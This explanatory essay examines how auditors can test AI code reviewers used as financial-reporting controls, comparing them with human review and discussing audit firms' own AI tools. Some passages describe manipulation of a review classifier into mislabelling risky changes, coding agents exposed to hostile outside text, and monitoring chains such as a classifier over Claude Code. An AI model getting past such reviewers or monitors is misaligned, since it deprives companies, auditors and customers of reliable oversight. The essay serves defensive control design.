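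Phamous and colleagues write that the worst result of a successful attack is one low-risk change getting automatic approval. That seems too optimistic, because an attacker would manipulate the classifier to get a low-risk label on a change that isn't low-risk. Vercel's fixed rules protect better against this because they send changes to protected files to a person regardless of the label. An auditor would therefore check whether the protected files include every file where a bad change could do serious damage. At the storage company, that means the billing code and the price table.

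Restricting automatic approval to trusted authors helps less when the author is a coding agent. The storage company may trust the agent's account, but the agent may have read a customer's message or an outside web page while writing the change. The company could send a change to a person for review whenever the agent has used outside material.

The lack of tools also limits what a reviewer can check. Vercel's classifier only has to judge risk from the changed code, the title and the description, but a reviewer looking for faults often needs to read other files or run the program. That reviewer could work in an isolated copy of the repository, with no access to customer data and no ability to change anything outside it. This would preserve much of the protection, although reading more material would give the reviewer more chances to encounter manipulative text.

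Passing three scenarios is limited evidence, because an attacker will avoid methods the reviewer is known to resist. Phamous and colleagues acknowledge this, citing research in which attacks on 12 published defences succeeded 71% to 100% of the time. An auditor should probably treat resistance to manipulation as lowering the risk, and rely on the fixed rules and human review for changes where one successful attack would be serious.

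### What the supplier's report leaves out

The storage company rents its reviewing model, so some of the relevant controls operate at the supplier. The supplier will probably offer its own SOC 2 report, which can provide evidence on matters such as who has access to customers' data and how the supplier approves changes to its systems. The report won't normally show that the model can recognise a wrong rounding rule.

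SOC 2 reports can include processing integrity, an optional category about whether a system's processing meets the supplier's objectives. A supplier could meet those objectives by processing every request completely and on time, even if the model approved faulty code. The report also can't cover the storage company's instructions or who it allows to edit them.

Qodo advises buyers to check a report's period, exceptions, customer responsibilities and subservice organisations, which are the companies the supplier depends on. These companies matter here because many review tools run on another company's model, and the tool vendor's report may leave out that company's controls entirely. Under the AICPA's criteria, companies therefore also consider the risks from their vendors' vendors.

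For ICFR, the PCAOB lets auditors use a report from the supplier's auditor when the service is part of the company's information system. An invoice-matching model fits that description fairly well, while a model that reviews billing code is a less obvious case. The report is usually a SOC 1, which concerns controls relevant to customers' financial reporting. The auditor has to consider what the report covers, whether the supplier's tests found problems, and whether the customer operates the controls that the supplier assumes it has.

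The supplier's report may also end well before the storage company's year-end. If it ended on 31 May, as Discourse's did, the gap would be seven months. The PCAOB calls for additional procedures after a significant gap, including asking management whether it knows of any changes at the supplier. Because management may not know, COSO's suggestion that companies may need to require vendors to tell them about changes is relevant here. The storage company could ask for this in its contract, along with fixed versions and enough notice to test a replacement before a version is withdrawn.

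The PCAOB also lets auditors test the customer's own controls over the service, such as the customer's independent re-performance of selected items. Such testing suits an AI reviewer better than a supplier's report does, because it produces evidence about the storage company's own changes. Uniqus similarly treats vendor evidence as an input to the assessment, not as proof that the control works.

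Controls that look separate can also fail together if they depend on the same supplier. If one model both reviews code and checks invoices, a bad update could weaken both controls at once. Uniqus recommends mapping these dependencies and keeping a tested fallback for the most important processes. The storage company's fallback is human review, so it should test in advance whether its engineers can review 75 changes a week.

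### The evidence file

An exception involving an AI reviewer often affects more than the sampled change. If the auditor samples one change and finds that an untested model version approved it, every other change that version approved has the same problem. The auditor would need to find out how long the version was in use before deciding how serious the exception is.

| Evidence | Question it answers | What would count as an exception |
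|---|---|---|
| List of releases, matched to the reviewer's log | Did every change that reached customers get a verdict? | A release with no approval |
| Code identifiers at approval and merge | Did the reviewer see the code that shipped? | An edit after approval with no new review |
| Copies of the contract and other inputs | Did the reviewer have the right information? | A missing, incomplete or outdated document |
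| Model version and settings | Which reviewer gave the verdict? | A version or setting that the company hadn't tested |
| Instructions in force and their approver | What did the company ask the reviewer to check? | An edit that only its author approved |
| Every verdict, with reasons | What did the reviewer conclude, and did anyone resubmit the change until it passed? | An unexplained approval of code that the reviewer had rejected |
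| Test results | Does anything besides a model's opinion support the change? | A skipped test, or an unapproved edit to the expected result |
| Merge event | Did approval come first? | A merge before the verdict |
| Accuracy tests for each version | Did this version catch enough faults? | No test, or more misses than the limit set beforehand |
| History of access, settings and account use | Could anyone change or bypass the reviewer? | An approval with no model request, or an unexplained period without blocking |
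| Records of manipulation tests and fallbacks | What happens if the input is hostile or the model fails? | An automatic approval after a failed or invalid review |
| Exception and emergency records | Did the company find and correct problems? | An emergency change with no later review, or an exception past its expiry date |
| Supplier's report and change notices | Which supplier controls has another auditor tested, and for what period? | An unexamined gap in dates, or a customer responsibility that the company doesn't carry out |

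## How reliable the human review it replaces is

An auditor could hold an AI reviewer to an absolute or a relative standard. Under the absolute standard, the reviewer has to catch enough faults for the company to meet its control objective, while under the relative standard it only has to do better than the engineers whose approvals auditors already accept.

The relative standard makes sense for a company choosing between human and model review. If the storage company's engineers miss half of the faults in its billing changes and a model misses 40%, rejecting the model because 40% sounds high leaves customers worse off. But improving on last year's control doesn't rule out a material weakness, because that control may have been inadequate. A better reviewer can also let more faults reach customers if the amount of code grows. Suppose the engineers used to receive 20 faulty billing changes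 a year and let 10 through. If coding agents double the number of changes and the share with faults stays the same, the model receives 40 faulty changes and lets 16 through.

An auditor therefore needs to apply the absolute standard to human reviewers as well as to AI. None of the four companies that reported results for AI approval has published how many faults its engineers miss.

### Approvals without comments

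Before replacing some of its human reviews, Vercel examined them and found that over half of the approvals had no comment and 18% took under five minutes. Phamous and colleagues conclude that mandatory review was "already theater".

The absence of comments doesn't prove that nobody reviewed a change. Someone who reads a correct change carefully may have nothing to add, and five minutes is enough to review a new button colour. After Vercel made review optional for low-risk changes, 70% of the reviews people still chose to do had no comments either.

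*Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026), by the software company PagerDuty, describes the same ambiguity. PagerDuty plans to let some of its coding agents' changes merge automatically, once people have approved enough changes of the same category without asking for revisions. But it acknowledges that an approval without revisions may mean that the work was excellent or that nobody looked closely. If nobody looked closely, the case for trusting the agent rests on the same weak review that the company wants to replace.

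Vercel's figures for high-risk changes are more worrying. About 12% of these changes got what the company calls a rubber stamp, and that share barely moved when the average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, so overwork was probably not the main cause. A person had also approved the redirect change behind Vercel's one incident-related rollback, despite the model's high-risk label, but one incident is weak evidence of how often people miss faults.

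### How many planted faults people find

Experiments with planted faults are better evidence, because the researchers know there was something to find. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 people, mostly software developers, reviewed a code change containing two bugs. One resembled the storage company's rounding problem. According to the documentation, customers at membership level 2 should get a 10% discount, but the code gave them none. That bug was found by 49% of reviewers and the other by 47%, while 28% found neither. Reviewers were more likely to find the discount bug when its file came first (61%) than when it came last (36%).

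These figures may overstate how reliable everyday review is, because the researchers excluded anyone who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes reviewing. But a company's own engineers know their code better than these volunteers did.

People are much worse at finding problems they haven't been asked to look for. *Less is More* (2022) reported how many reviewers found two planted security vulnerabilities. Without special instructions, 3% found the first and 21% found the second. Among reviewers told to focus on security, about 46% found the first and 62% found the second. A company that wants better human review could start by telling its engineers what to look for.

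*The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents supersede human inspection, cites a Microsoft study that found reviews rarely catch deep logic errors and are mainly valuable for sharing knowledge and keeping code easy to maintain. The results of the planted-bug experiments are less negative but still suggest that a human approval is weak evidence that a change has no faults.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each review four pieces of code, three with planted bugs. The researchers randomly varied whether a label said the author had used AI and whether it described the author as junior or senior. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings. But engineers rated the same code as less readable and less secure when the label described its author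 as junior, so a senior engineer's mistakes may get an easier review. The researchers measured opinions of the code, not how many bugs the engineers found. However, some engineers left no comments even on faulty code, and the researchers had to make at least one comment compulsory partway through.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they read code. All the code was human-written, but some was labelled as AI-written. They looked at that code for longer, up to 60% longer when it was complex, but scanned it no more thoroughly. This study didn't measure how many faults they found either.

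In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and 30% said they skim it or run it immediately. Nearly all had accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. The respondents had generated this code themselves, and a colleague reviewing it might be more careful.

Human review may also get worse as AI writes more of the code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company, found that AI-assisted writing increases the burden on reviewers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that about 80% of ordinary pull requests in public repositories for AI research got a formal review from someone other than the author. The rate for AI-written pull requests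 was typically about eight percentage points lower, though that gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor. The rate was below 30% for accounts that use automation to submit large numbers of changes.

Reviewers could also lose skill. Carrasco (2016) had junior auditors review audit documents with planted errors, and those who had first prepared such work themselves found more of the mechanical errors. If the storage company's engineers stop writing billing code, they may become worse at reviewing it. If an AI reviewer only has to match them, the standard it must meet would then fall too.

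### Checking a machine's answer

Many companies will have an engineer approve changes after reading an AI reviewer's verdict. This arrangement is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and discount evidence against it.

Some of the clearest measurements of human review come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

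Training doesn't seem to prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All the physicians could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, but for one group the researchers had put errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. That group's diagnostic accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group given error-free suggestions, according to the healthcare newsletter writer Patel.

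Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a similar pattern when people solving reasoning problems could consult a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in the first experiment, people who opened the chat followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Accuracy was about 46% without help, 71% when the chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong. In later experiments, paying people for correct answers improved their performance overall, but wrong advice still reduced it.

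Other studies find much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts dropped a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) puts the rate at 9.0% for members of the public and 3.9% for cadets at the US Military Academy. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. These percentages aren't comparable with Shaw and Nave's 80%, which counts only cases where the advice was wrong and the person had asked for it. People in both studies also gave their own answer before seeing the machine's, which may have protected them from wrong advice. The storage company could have its engineers record a verdict before the AI's appears.

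How a company sets up the approval step could also affect how reliable the review is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort. Many review tools let a reviewer approve work with one click but require an explanation to reject it.

Farrell (2026) writes in *Your firm's review process runs on a signal AI doesn't send* that accounting reviewers also find it harder to tell which parts of AI output need scrutiny, because all of it looks excellent.

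There is less direct evidence about code. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people an AI's recommendations on real pull requests. Participants followed 89% of the recommendations when the AI also gave review comments. Adding detailed explanations increased trust but slightly reduced agreement, perhaps because it gave people more to question. These agreement rates don't measure automation bias, because agreement is a problem only when the AI is wrong. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists automation bias in reviewing AI-written changes as a subject for future controlled studies.

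### Testing a manager's signature

Auditors are supposed to test human approvals too. Many controls over financial reporting are management review controls, in which a manager reviews and signs off on something like an estimate or a reconciliation. The PCAOB, which inspects audit firms' work, can issue a deficiency finding if an auditor hasn't tested such a control enough.

PCAOB staff guidance on finding the causes of deficiencies uses the example of an audit firm that did too little testing of management review controls over a business combination. One cause was that the audit partner appeared to rely heavily on a senior manager who was new to the team, so the partner's review was also inadequate. PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) lists the auditing of internal control over financial reporting among the areas with recurring deficiencies from 2022 to 2024.

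Deficiency rates have since fallen sharply. Deloitte's went from 21% in 2023 to 14% in 2024 and 5% in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) questions whether better auditing explains the improvement across the largest firms, since a change in inspection methods or regulatory attitude could also have lowered the rates.

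These rates don't measure how often managers miss errors. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* explains that the inspected audits may not be representative and that a finding doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. Still, the findings make it harder to argue that a human signature alone should satisfy an auditor. An auditor who asks how the storage company knows that its model catches rounding errors should also ask how it knows that its engineers catch them.

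### Whether AI faces a double standard

In practice, auditors may not ask how reliable the human review is. They usually accept an engineer's approval if she is qualified and the record shows that she gave it before release, but they may require the AI reviewer to pass a test with planted faults. Rapps (2026), in *How skepticism toward AI may improve audit quality*, calls this "the AI double standard" but thinks scepticism about AI could raise the standard of transparency across the audit process.

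One reply is that human errors are more varied and spread more slowly. Before Vercel introduced its system, a reviewer handled about 13 of the repository's 400 or more weekly pull requests, so one careless reviewer could do only limited damage. A faulty AI reviewer can make the same mistake on every change it reads. In an experiment by Zietsman, Claude reviewed a function that used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In all five runs, it missed this planted fault, raised a different issue and declared the code correct. About half of the people in *First Come First Served* found the discount bug, so a second reviewer would have had a reasonable chance of catching it if the first missed it.

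If each change gets only one reviewer, variety among reviewers doesn't reduce the number of missed faults, but it changes their combined effect. If engineers miss half of all billing faults at random, some customers pay too much and others too little, so the errors partly offset each other. With a model that also misses half but always accepts rounding up, the overcharges accumulate and are more likely to become material.

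Human errors aren't always varied, though. In *Less is More*, 97% of the uninstructed reviewers missed the same vulnerability. A model's repeated error is also easier to correct once someone has found it. The storage company can change the model's instructions, use its log to find the affected changes and review them again. If thirty engineers share a misunderstanding, the company has to correct each engineer, and it may not be able to tell from their approvals who had it.

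The reply therefore justifies testing AI differently, but not requiring it to catch more faults than a person in the same role. A seeded-error test is also more informative for a model than for an engineer, because the model's result applies to every review by that version, while one engineer's result is weak evidence about her colleagues.

### What a fair trial would need

Published miss rates for people and models come from different tests, so comparing them can be badly misleading. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, AI reviewers accepted about 1% of buggy benchmark programs, while the people in *First Come First Served* missed about half of the planted bugs. But the best Claude model Shen and colleagues tested approved 45% of the incorrect patches, so the choice of faults can evidently matter as much as the choice of reviewer.

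A fair trial would give everyone the same items. The storage company could take 120 billing changes, plant a fault in 60 of them, and have three groups review each one:

- an engineer working alone
- the AI reviewer working alone
- an engineer who also sees the AI's verdict

The company should assign engineers to changes at random, so that the best reviewers don't get the easiest work, and no engineer should review the same change twice. Everyone needs the same contract and the same instruction to look for billing errors, and the 120 changes should arrive unannounced among ordinary work. The company should also hide the author's name and seniority, given what Butler and colleagues found. Even with 60 faults, the result would be rough, since a gap of less than about 18 percentage points between two groups' miss rates could easily be chance.

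The third group tests the arrangement that the strict position recommends. Its most useful result would be the share of the AI's missed faults that the engineer catches. If that share is small, requiring a person to approve each change makes someone accountable but adds little protection against faults.

The closest existing trial, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024), planted 48 issues in 12 small programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. In a third of the reviews, the developers worked alone and found a median of 50% of the planted issues. In another third, they started from a review by GPT-4 and also found a median of 50%. GPT-4's own reviews had found 42% on average.

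Developers who were given GPT-4's review kept 89% of its findings but added almost none of the planted issues it had missed. They mostly looked at the code it had flagged, and they saved no time. For the remaining reviews, the researchers gave developers a complete list of the planted issues and told them an AI had written it. Developers usually kept the whole list, so people can benefit from a very good AI reviewer. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has finished their own.

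GPT-4 is now much weaker than the models companies would use, and most of the planted issues concerned maintainability rather than incorrect behaviour. No published trial appears to repeat the full comparison with a current model. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with over 200 engineers in which an AI assistant cut average review time by 23%, but a faster review may miss just as many faults.

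Medicine has better trials of people working with AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomised 70 clinicians in a trial of a system where the clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis and the AI then combined them. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the system improved on conventional resources but did not clearly beat the AI alone. It also reports that two earlier trials with GPT-4 did not show an automatic advantage from combining people with AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no evidence that people who consulted a language model were more accurate than the model alone. These results may not carry over to billing code, where an engineer might know something about the contract that the model doesn't.

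A company that can't run a full trial could periodically return a category of work to full human review and compare the results, as PagerDuty suggests. If the storage company chose those periods at random and planted the same faults during both human and AI review, it would learn whether its engineers catch anything that the AI reviewer misses.

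## When the auditor also relies on AI

A person would need months to read all 3,860 code changes that the storage company's AI reviewer approved in a year, so the audit firm has an obvious reason to give the job to a model. If it does, the coding agent writes the rounding change, the reviewing model approves it, the auditor's model tests the approval, and no person has to read the code.

Parts of this chain already exist. PCAOB's *From One Acorn to a Thousand Forests*, an April 2026 lecture by board member George Botic, describes the insurer Lemonade, where one AI agent decides without human involvement whether to pay claims and another tests and deploys new code. Audit tools are improving quickly too. CFO Brew's *How AI is reshaping the audit* reports that tools that could read only PDFs six months earlier can now process 30 types of data and match information across two sets of records.

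### How one error could pass all three

The three models could all come from one supplier or run on the same underlying model, even if their product names differ. Models from different suppliers may still read the same documents. If the company's evidence includes a ticket with the mistaken instruction "round up partial gigabytes", the ticket would mislead the auditor's model too.

Suppose 80 of the 3,860 approved changes are faulty. If the auditor's model catches 60% of them, it finds 48, and the auditor has good reason to doubt the control. The more the auditor's model has in common with the reviewer, the fewer of these faults it finds and the better the control looks. A model that shares the reviewer's blind spots might catch only 10%, or eight faults, which would suggest an error rate of about 0.2% when the true rate is 2.1%.

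It is still better for the auditor to use both a model and an engineer than to go back to sampling sixty changes. An engineer who re-reviewed sixty changes and caught half of the faults in them would have slightly less than an even chance of finding any. The auditor's model finds eight because it reads every change, even though it is unreliable on each one. If the engineer then re-reviewed 300 of the changes that both models had passed, and again caught half of the faults, she would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one. She would probably find two or three, enough to show that the model's eight was a serious undercount.

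Checking against an outside fact can be even more effective. The contract requires rounding to the nearest gigabyte, so a customer who used 10.4 gigabytes should pay for 10. If the auditor calculates this by hand and the first bill charges for 11, the error is plain, no matter how many models approved the code.

The audit firm can also check for correlated errors before it relies on its model. The company's records should identify the model its reviewer uses, and the firm should know which model it uses itself. The firm could then test its own model on faults that the company's reviewer is known to have missed. The model's average accuracy is much less informative, because a model that is accurate overall can still miss many of these faults if its errors are correlated with the reviewer's.

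### What the PCAOB has said

PCAOB chair Demetrios (Jim) Logothetis thinks AI can do only part of an auditor's job but will make accounting stronger, according to *PCAOB's Logothetis* (Hood, 2026).

In a December 2025 PCAOB speech, *Like a Sentinel Standing Watch, the Financial Statement Auditor Is Indispensable*, Botic said that AI can already analyse entire populations of items in some situations, which makes auditors less likely to miss irregularities. He expected automation to leave them more time for judgement, but warned that auditors who depend on AI may lose some of their scepticism and their ability to judge for themselves.

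By April, Botic was asking how much "cognitive work" audit teams should hand over. He could easily imagine AI performing an entire audit but questioned whether it should. He recommended a framework that considers both how ambiguous a task is and how serious an error would be. Automation does well at basic classification, where both are low, while people remain important where both are high. Both speeches give Botic's own views, not the Board's.

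In the storage company's audit, checking that each approval came before the merge is unambiguous, and ordinary software can do it. Deciding whether the approvals were right is ambiguous, and mistakes could have serious consequences, so Botic's framework would keep people involved. Unfortunately, this work also takes people the longest.

Botic worries about who will review the AI's work. Junior auditors have traditionally learned by performing basic procedures under supervision. If AI takes over those procedures, new auditors will have to review work they have never done themselves, and he doubts they will have the knowledge to do so. Carrasco's experiment with junior auditors suggests that he is right to worry. Raconteur reports that KPMG cut its graduate intake from 1,399 in 2023 to 942 in 2025, although the cut could have causes other than AI.

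The PCAOB's rules give less direct guidance than the speeches because its amendments on technology-assisted analysis don't address AI specifically. GRC Report's *SEC Approves PCAOB's Audit Reforms* quotes the PCAOB's then chair, Erica Williams, as saying the amendments reduce the risk that auditors who use such analysis give an opinion without "relevant and reliable audit evidence". An audit firm therefore still has to show why its model's clean result is reliable, even if the model read every change.

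More detailed rules may follow. *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the PCAOB asked for comments in spring 2026 on whether its standards need updating for AI. MindBridge, which sells machine-learning software to auditors, replied that more guidance would help firms use such tools with confidence.

Avoiding AI also has risks. In *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025), a speech to a PCAOB advisory group, a board member argued that the PCAOB must not be the one major regulator that inadvertently discourages useful technology. An auditor who avoids AI because the rules are unclear may end up relying on the sample of sixty, which would probably contain only one or two of the 80 faulty changes.

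### Quality control inside the audit firm

QC 1000, the PCAOB's standard on audit firms' own quality control, takes effect on 15 December 2026. It requires a firm to design a system that responds to the particular risks of its practice. If a firm uses a model to test clients' controls, those risks presumably include the model's mistakes.

The PCAOB (2026) amended QC 1000 in September to reduce its cost. The SEC has since approved the changes, as CPA Practice Advisor reported on 3 November in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (2026). Prickett (2026) confirms in *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation* that the effective date stayed the same.

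Under one amendment, a firm that finds a deficiency in one audit now has to look for similar deficiencies in its other audits only if the first deficiency led, or could lead, to insufficient evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. A faulty AI tool would often still trigger this narrower duty. If a firm's model wrongly cleared the storage company's approvals, it may have done the same for every client whose code it read, and those audits could lack sufficient evidence too.

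Under another amendment, a firm can consider its other safeguards when deciding whether it has a quality control deficiency. If engineers re-review a sample of the changes the model passes, the firm could argue that this makes up for the model's weaknesses. The strength of that argument depends on the sample. Sixty changes would support it only weakly, and 300 would support it much better.

The PCAOB also dropped a requirement for the largest firms to have an external quality control function, meaning someone from outside who would evaluate the firm's judgements about its own systems. Ho reports in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* that this was one of the most contentious parts of the standard. That person could have asked whether a firm had measured its AI tools' errors, a check that now depends more on the PCAOB's inspectors.

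Those inspectors will probably look harder at firms' quality control systems. In June 2026, PCAOB Chairman Logothetis said inspections should focus mainly on quality control, with reviews of individual audits showing how the system works in practice (*PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*). Inspectors currently draw broader conclusions from a non-statistical sample of audits and do relatively little direct testing of the system.

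This shift suits AI tools, because one tool may affect hundreds of audits and an inspector who finds a fault in it learns something about all of them. But a firm's documents could describe careful human oversight while its staff accept the model's output without checking it. Inspectors would discover this only by opening the audit files, which Logothetis says they will continue to do.

### Whether audit firms measure their own tools

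A review by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), found that none of the six largest audit firms had a formal process to monitor or quantify AI's effect on audit quality, although they used the technology widely, Raconteur reports.

The finding doesn't show that AI has made audits worse. The firms may have tested individual tools before using them, even if they didn't track the effect on finished audits. But a firm that hasn't tracked that effect would struggle to show that its model finds more faulty approvals than its staff did. It would also be awkward for its auditors to demand a measured miss rate from the storage company without having one for the model they used to check it.

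The FRC followed up in March 2026 with guidance on generative and agentic AI. It thinks these tools could significantly improve audits, but it identifies three risks. A tool's output may be deficient, people may misuse the output, or the firm's method may not comply with auditing standards. In the storage company's audit, the first risk would occur if the model cleared a faulty change, the second if an auditor treated the model's eight exceptions as a complete list, and the third if the firm's method let the model's reading replace a test that the standards require.

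The guidance recommends safeguards such as sound system design, certification of tools, staff training and human review. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, notes that the guidance also covers testing and validation but creates no new auditing standards. According to *AI related risks in audit*, by the accountants' professional body ACCA, the audit firm and the partner in charge remain fully responsible for quality whatever tool they use. ACCA advises firms to make aligning with the guidance a priority because the FRC calls it a foundation for future work. These sources don't establish whether the six firms have begun to measure what the earlier review found they weren't measuring.

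PwC is one example of how a large firm describes its own practice. In September, Cohn (2026) reported in *PwC puts guardrails on AI in audit with human oversight* that the firm has been using more AI while taking care to control it. In *Experience beyond numbers*, PwC promises safeguards at every step, with professionals directing, supervising and reviewing the work.

These are the right people to involve, but it is unclear from the description what their review consists of. An auditor who reads the model's list of exceptions and agrees with each one does not learn what the model missed. Finding that out requires re-reviewing changes the model passed, which takes much longer.

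PwC told CFO Brew that it tracks its tools' usefulness and performance over time, but that for many tools the bigger test is whether they helped and made the work faster (*A look at PwC's next generation audit*, 2025). Speed is a reasonable test for software that summarises meetings, but it could be misleading for a model that tests controls. A model that overlooks most faults leaves the auditor with fewer exceptions to investigate, and so saves more time.

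In Raconteur's report, Clare Walsh of the Institute of Analytics doubts that a company could ever prove that an AI audit tool detects everything regulators expect. She is probably right, but nobody can prove that about an audit team either. A firm could still plant 59 faults in a copy of a client's records and check whether its model misses any.

### When AI developers monitor AI

Anthropic runs a similar chain on its own product. Claude Code does the work, a classifier decides whether to allow its riskier actions, and outside testers have attacked the classifier. Anthropic published a 17% miss rate on real cases from its own first test, but Vorwerck's account of the outside attacks doesn't include how many the testers tried or how many succeeded, so readers have to trust the company's summary.

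Investors can't read an auditor's working papers, but PCAOB inspectors can. Botic said in the PCAOB's April lecture that inspectors examined parts of more than 880 audits in 2025. Similarly, a developer that won't publish its outside testers' results could show them to a second assessor, who could confirm that the developer had described them fairly.

### Whether every checker needs a checker

If the storage company can't trust its first model without a second to check it, or the second without the auditor's model, it seems to need a fourth model to check the auditor's. According to this objection, adding checkers never justifies relying on the result, because the last one is always unchecked.

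The same objection came up before US law required audits of public companies. At a Senate hearing in 1933, Colonel Arthur Carter, who led the accounting firm Haskins & Sells, argued that independent accountants should audit companies' books. Senator Alben Barkley asked who would audit the auditors, and Carter answered, "our conscience". Botic, who tells the story in his April lecture, adds that conscience was not always enough. The profession set up a system of peer review in the 1970s, the collapse of Enron and WorldCom exposed its weaknesses, and Congress created the PCAOB in 2002. Peer review and the PCAOB each added another checker, but Barkley's question applies to them too.

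Audits were still useful in the meantime, because an auditor can do more than ask someone else's opinion. An auditor who counts the stock in a warehouse needs to be honest and able to count, but doesn't need another expert to confirm that the boxes exist. The regress ends the same way for AI if one of the checks rests on evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. A fourth model wouldn't provide that evidence. Raconteur also reports that Deloitte, EY and PwC are developing services to assess AI systems, but these wouldn't provide it either if the assessors relied on another model.

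Several kinds of evidence could end the chain at the storage company, although a model could creep back into each of them:

| Evidence | What it can establish | How a model could creep back in |
|---|---|---|
| A bill worked out by hand from the signed contract | Whether this customer's bill is right | The auditor uses an AI summary of the contract |
| The customer's direct confirmation of the price and rounding rule | Whether the company has the terms the customer agreed to | The customer lets an AI agent answer the request |
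| A planted fault with an answer that a person fixed beforehand | Whether each model catches that kind of fault | A model writes the answer key or grades the results |
| A payment record obtained from the bank | Whether the customer paid | A model extracts the figures and nobody checks them |
| A sample re-reviewed by an engineer who hasn't seen the verdicts | Whether the approvals were right, as far as she can tell | She asks an AI assistant to explain the code |

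No single row of the table is enough. The bank's record would not expose the rounding error, because customers overcharged by a few cents usually pay anyway. The engineer may misread the contract herself. A bank statement that passes through the company's systems is also weaker evidence than one that comes directly from the bank. McGowan reports that the PCAOB issued a policy statement in September 2025 on judging the reliability of external electronic information that a company supplies.

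People still have to choose and interpret the evidence, and they make mistakes, so a defender of the regress objection could reply that this only moves the problem. But that objection applies to all auditing. An auditor's opinion gives reasonable assurance, which means the remaining errors are unlikely enough, and small enough, that investors or customers can rely on the report. It has never required a checker who can't be wrong. If three similar models miss an error, a fourth is quite likely to miss it too, but the error is much less likely to make a hand calculation from the contract come out at 11 gigabytes.

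The objection is harder to answer when there are few outside facts. Suppose the coding agent changes how the storage company checks users' passwords. No contract or bank statement records whether the new code is secure, and customers may not complain until someone has stolen their data. The auditor can plant known weaknesses and hire specialists to try to break in, but both methods mainly test for the kinds of flaw people already know to look for. Human review has the same limit, as the missed vulnerabilities in *Less is More* showed. The auditor can therefore end the chain much more convincingly for billing code than for password checks, even if the same three models handle both.
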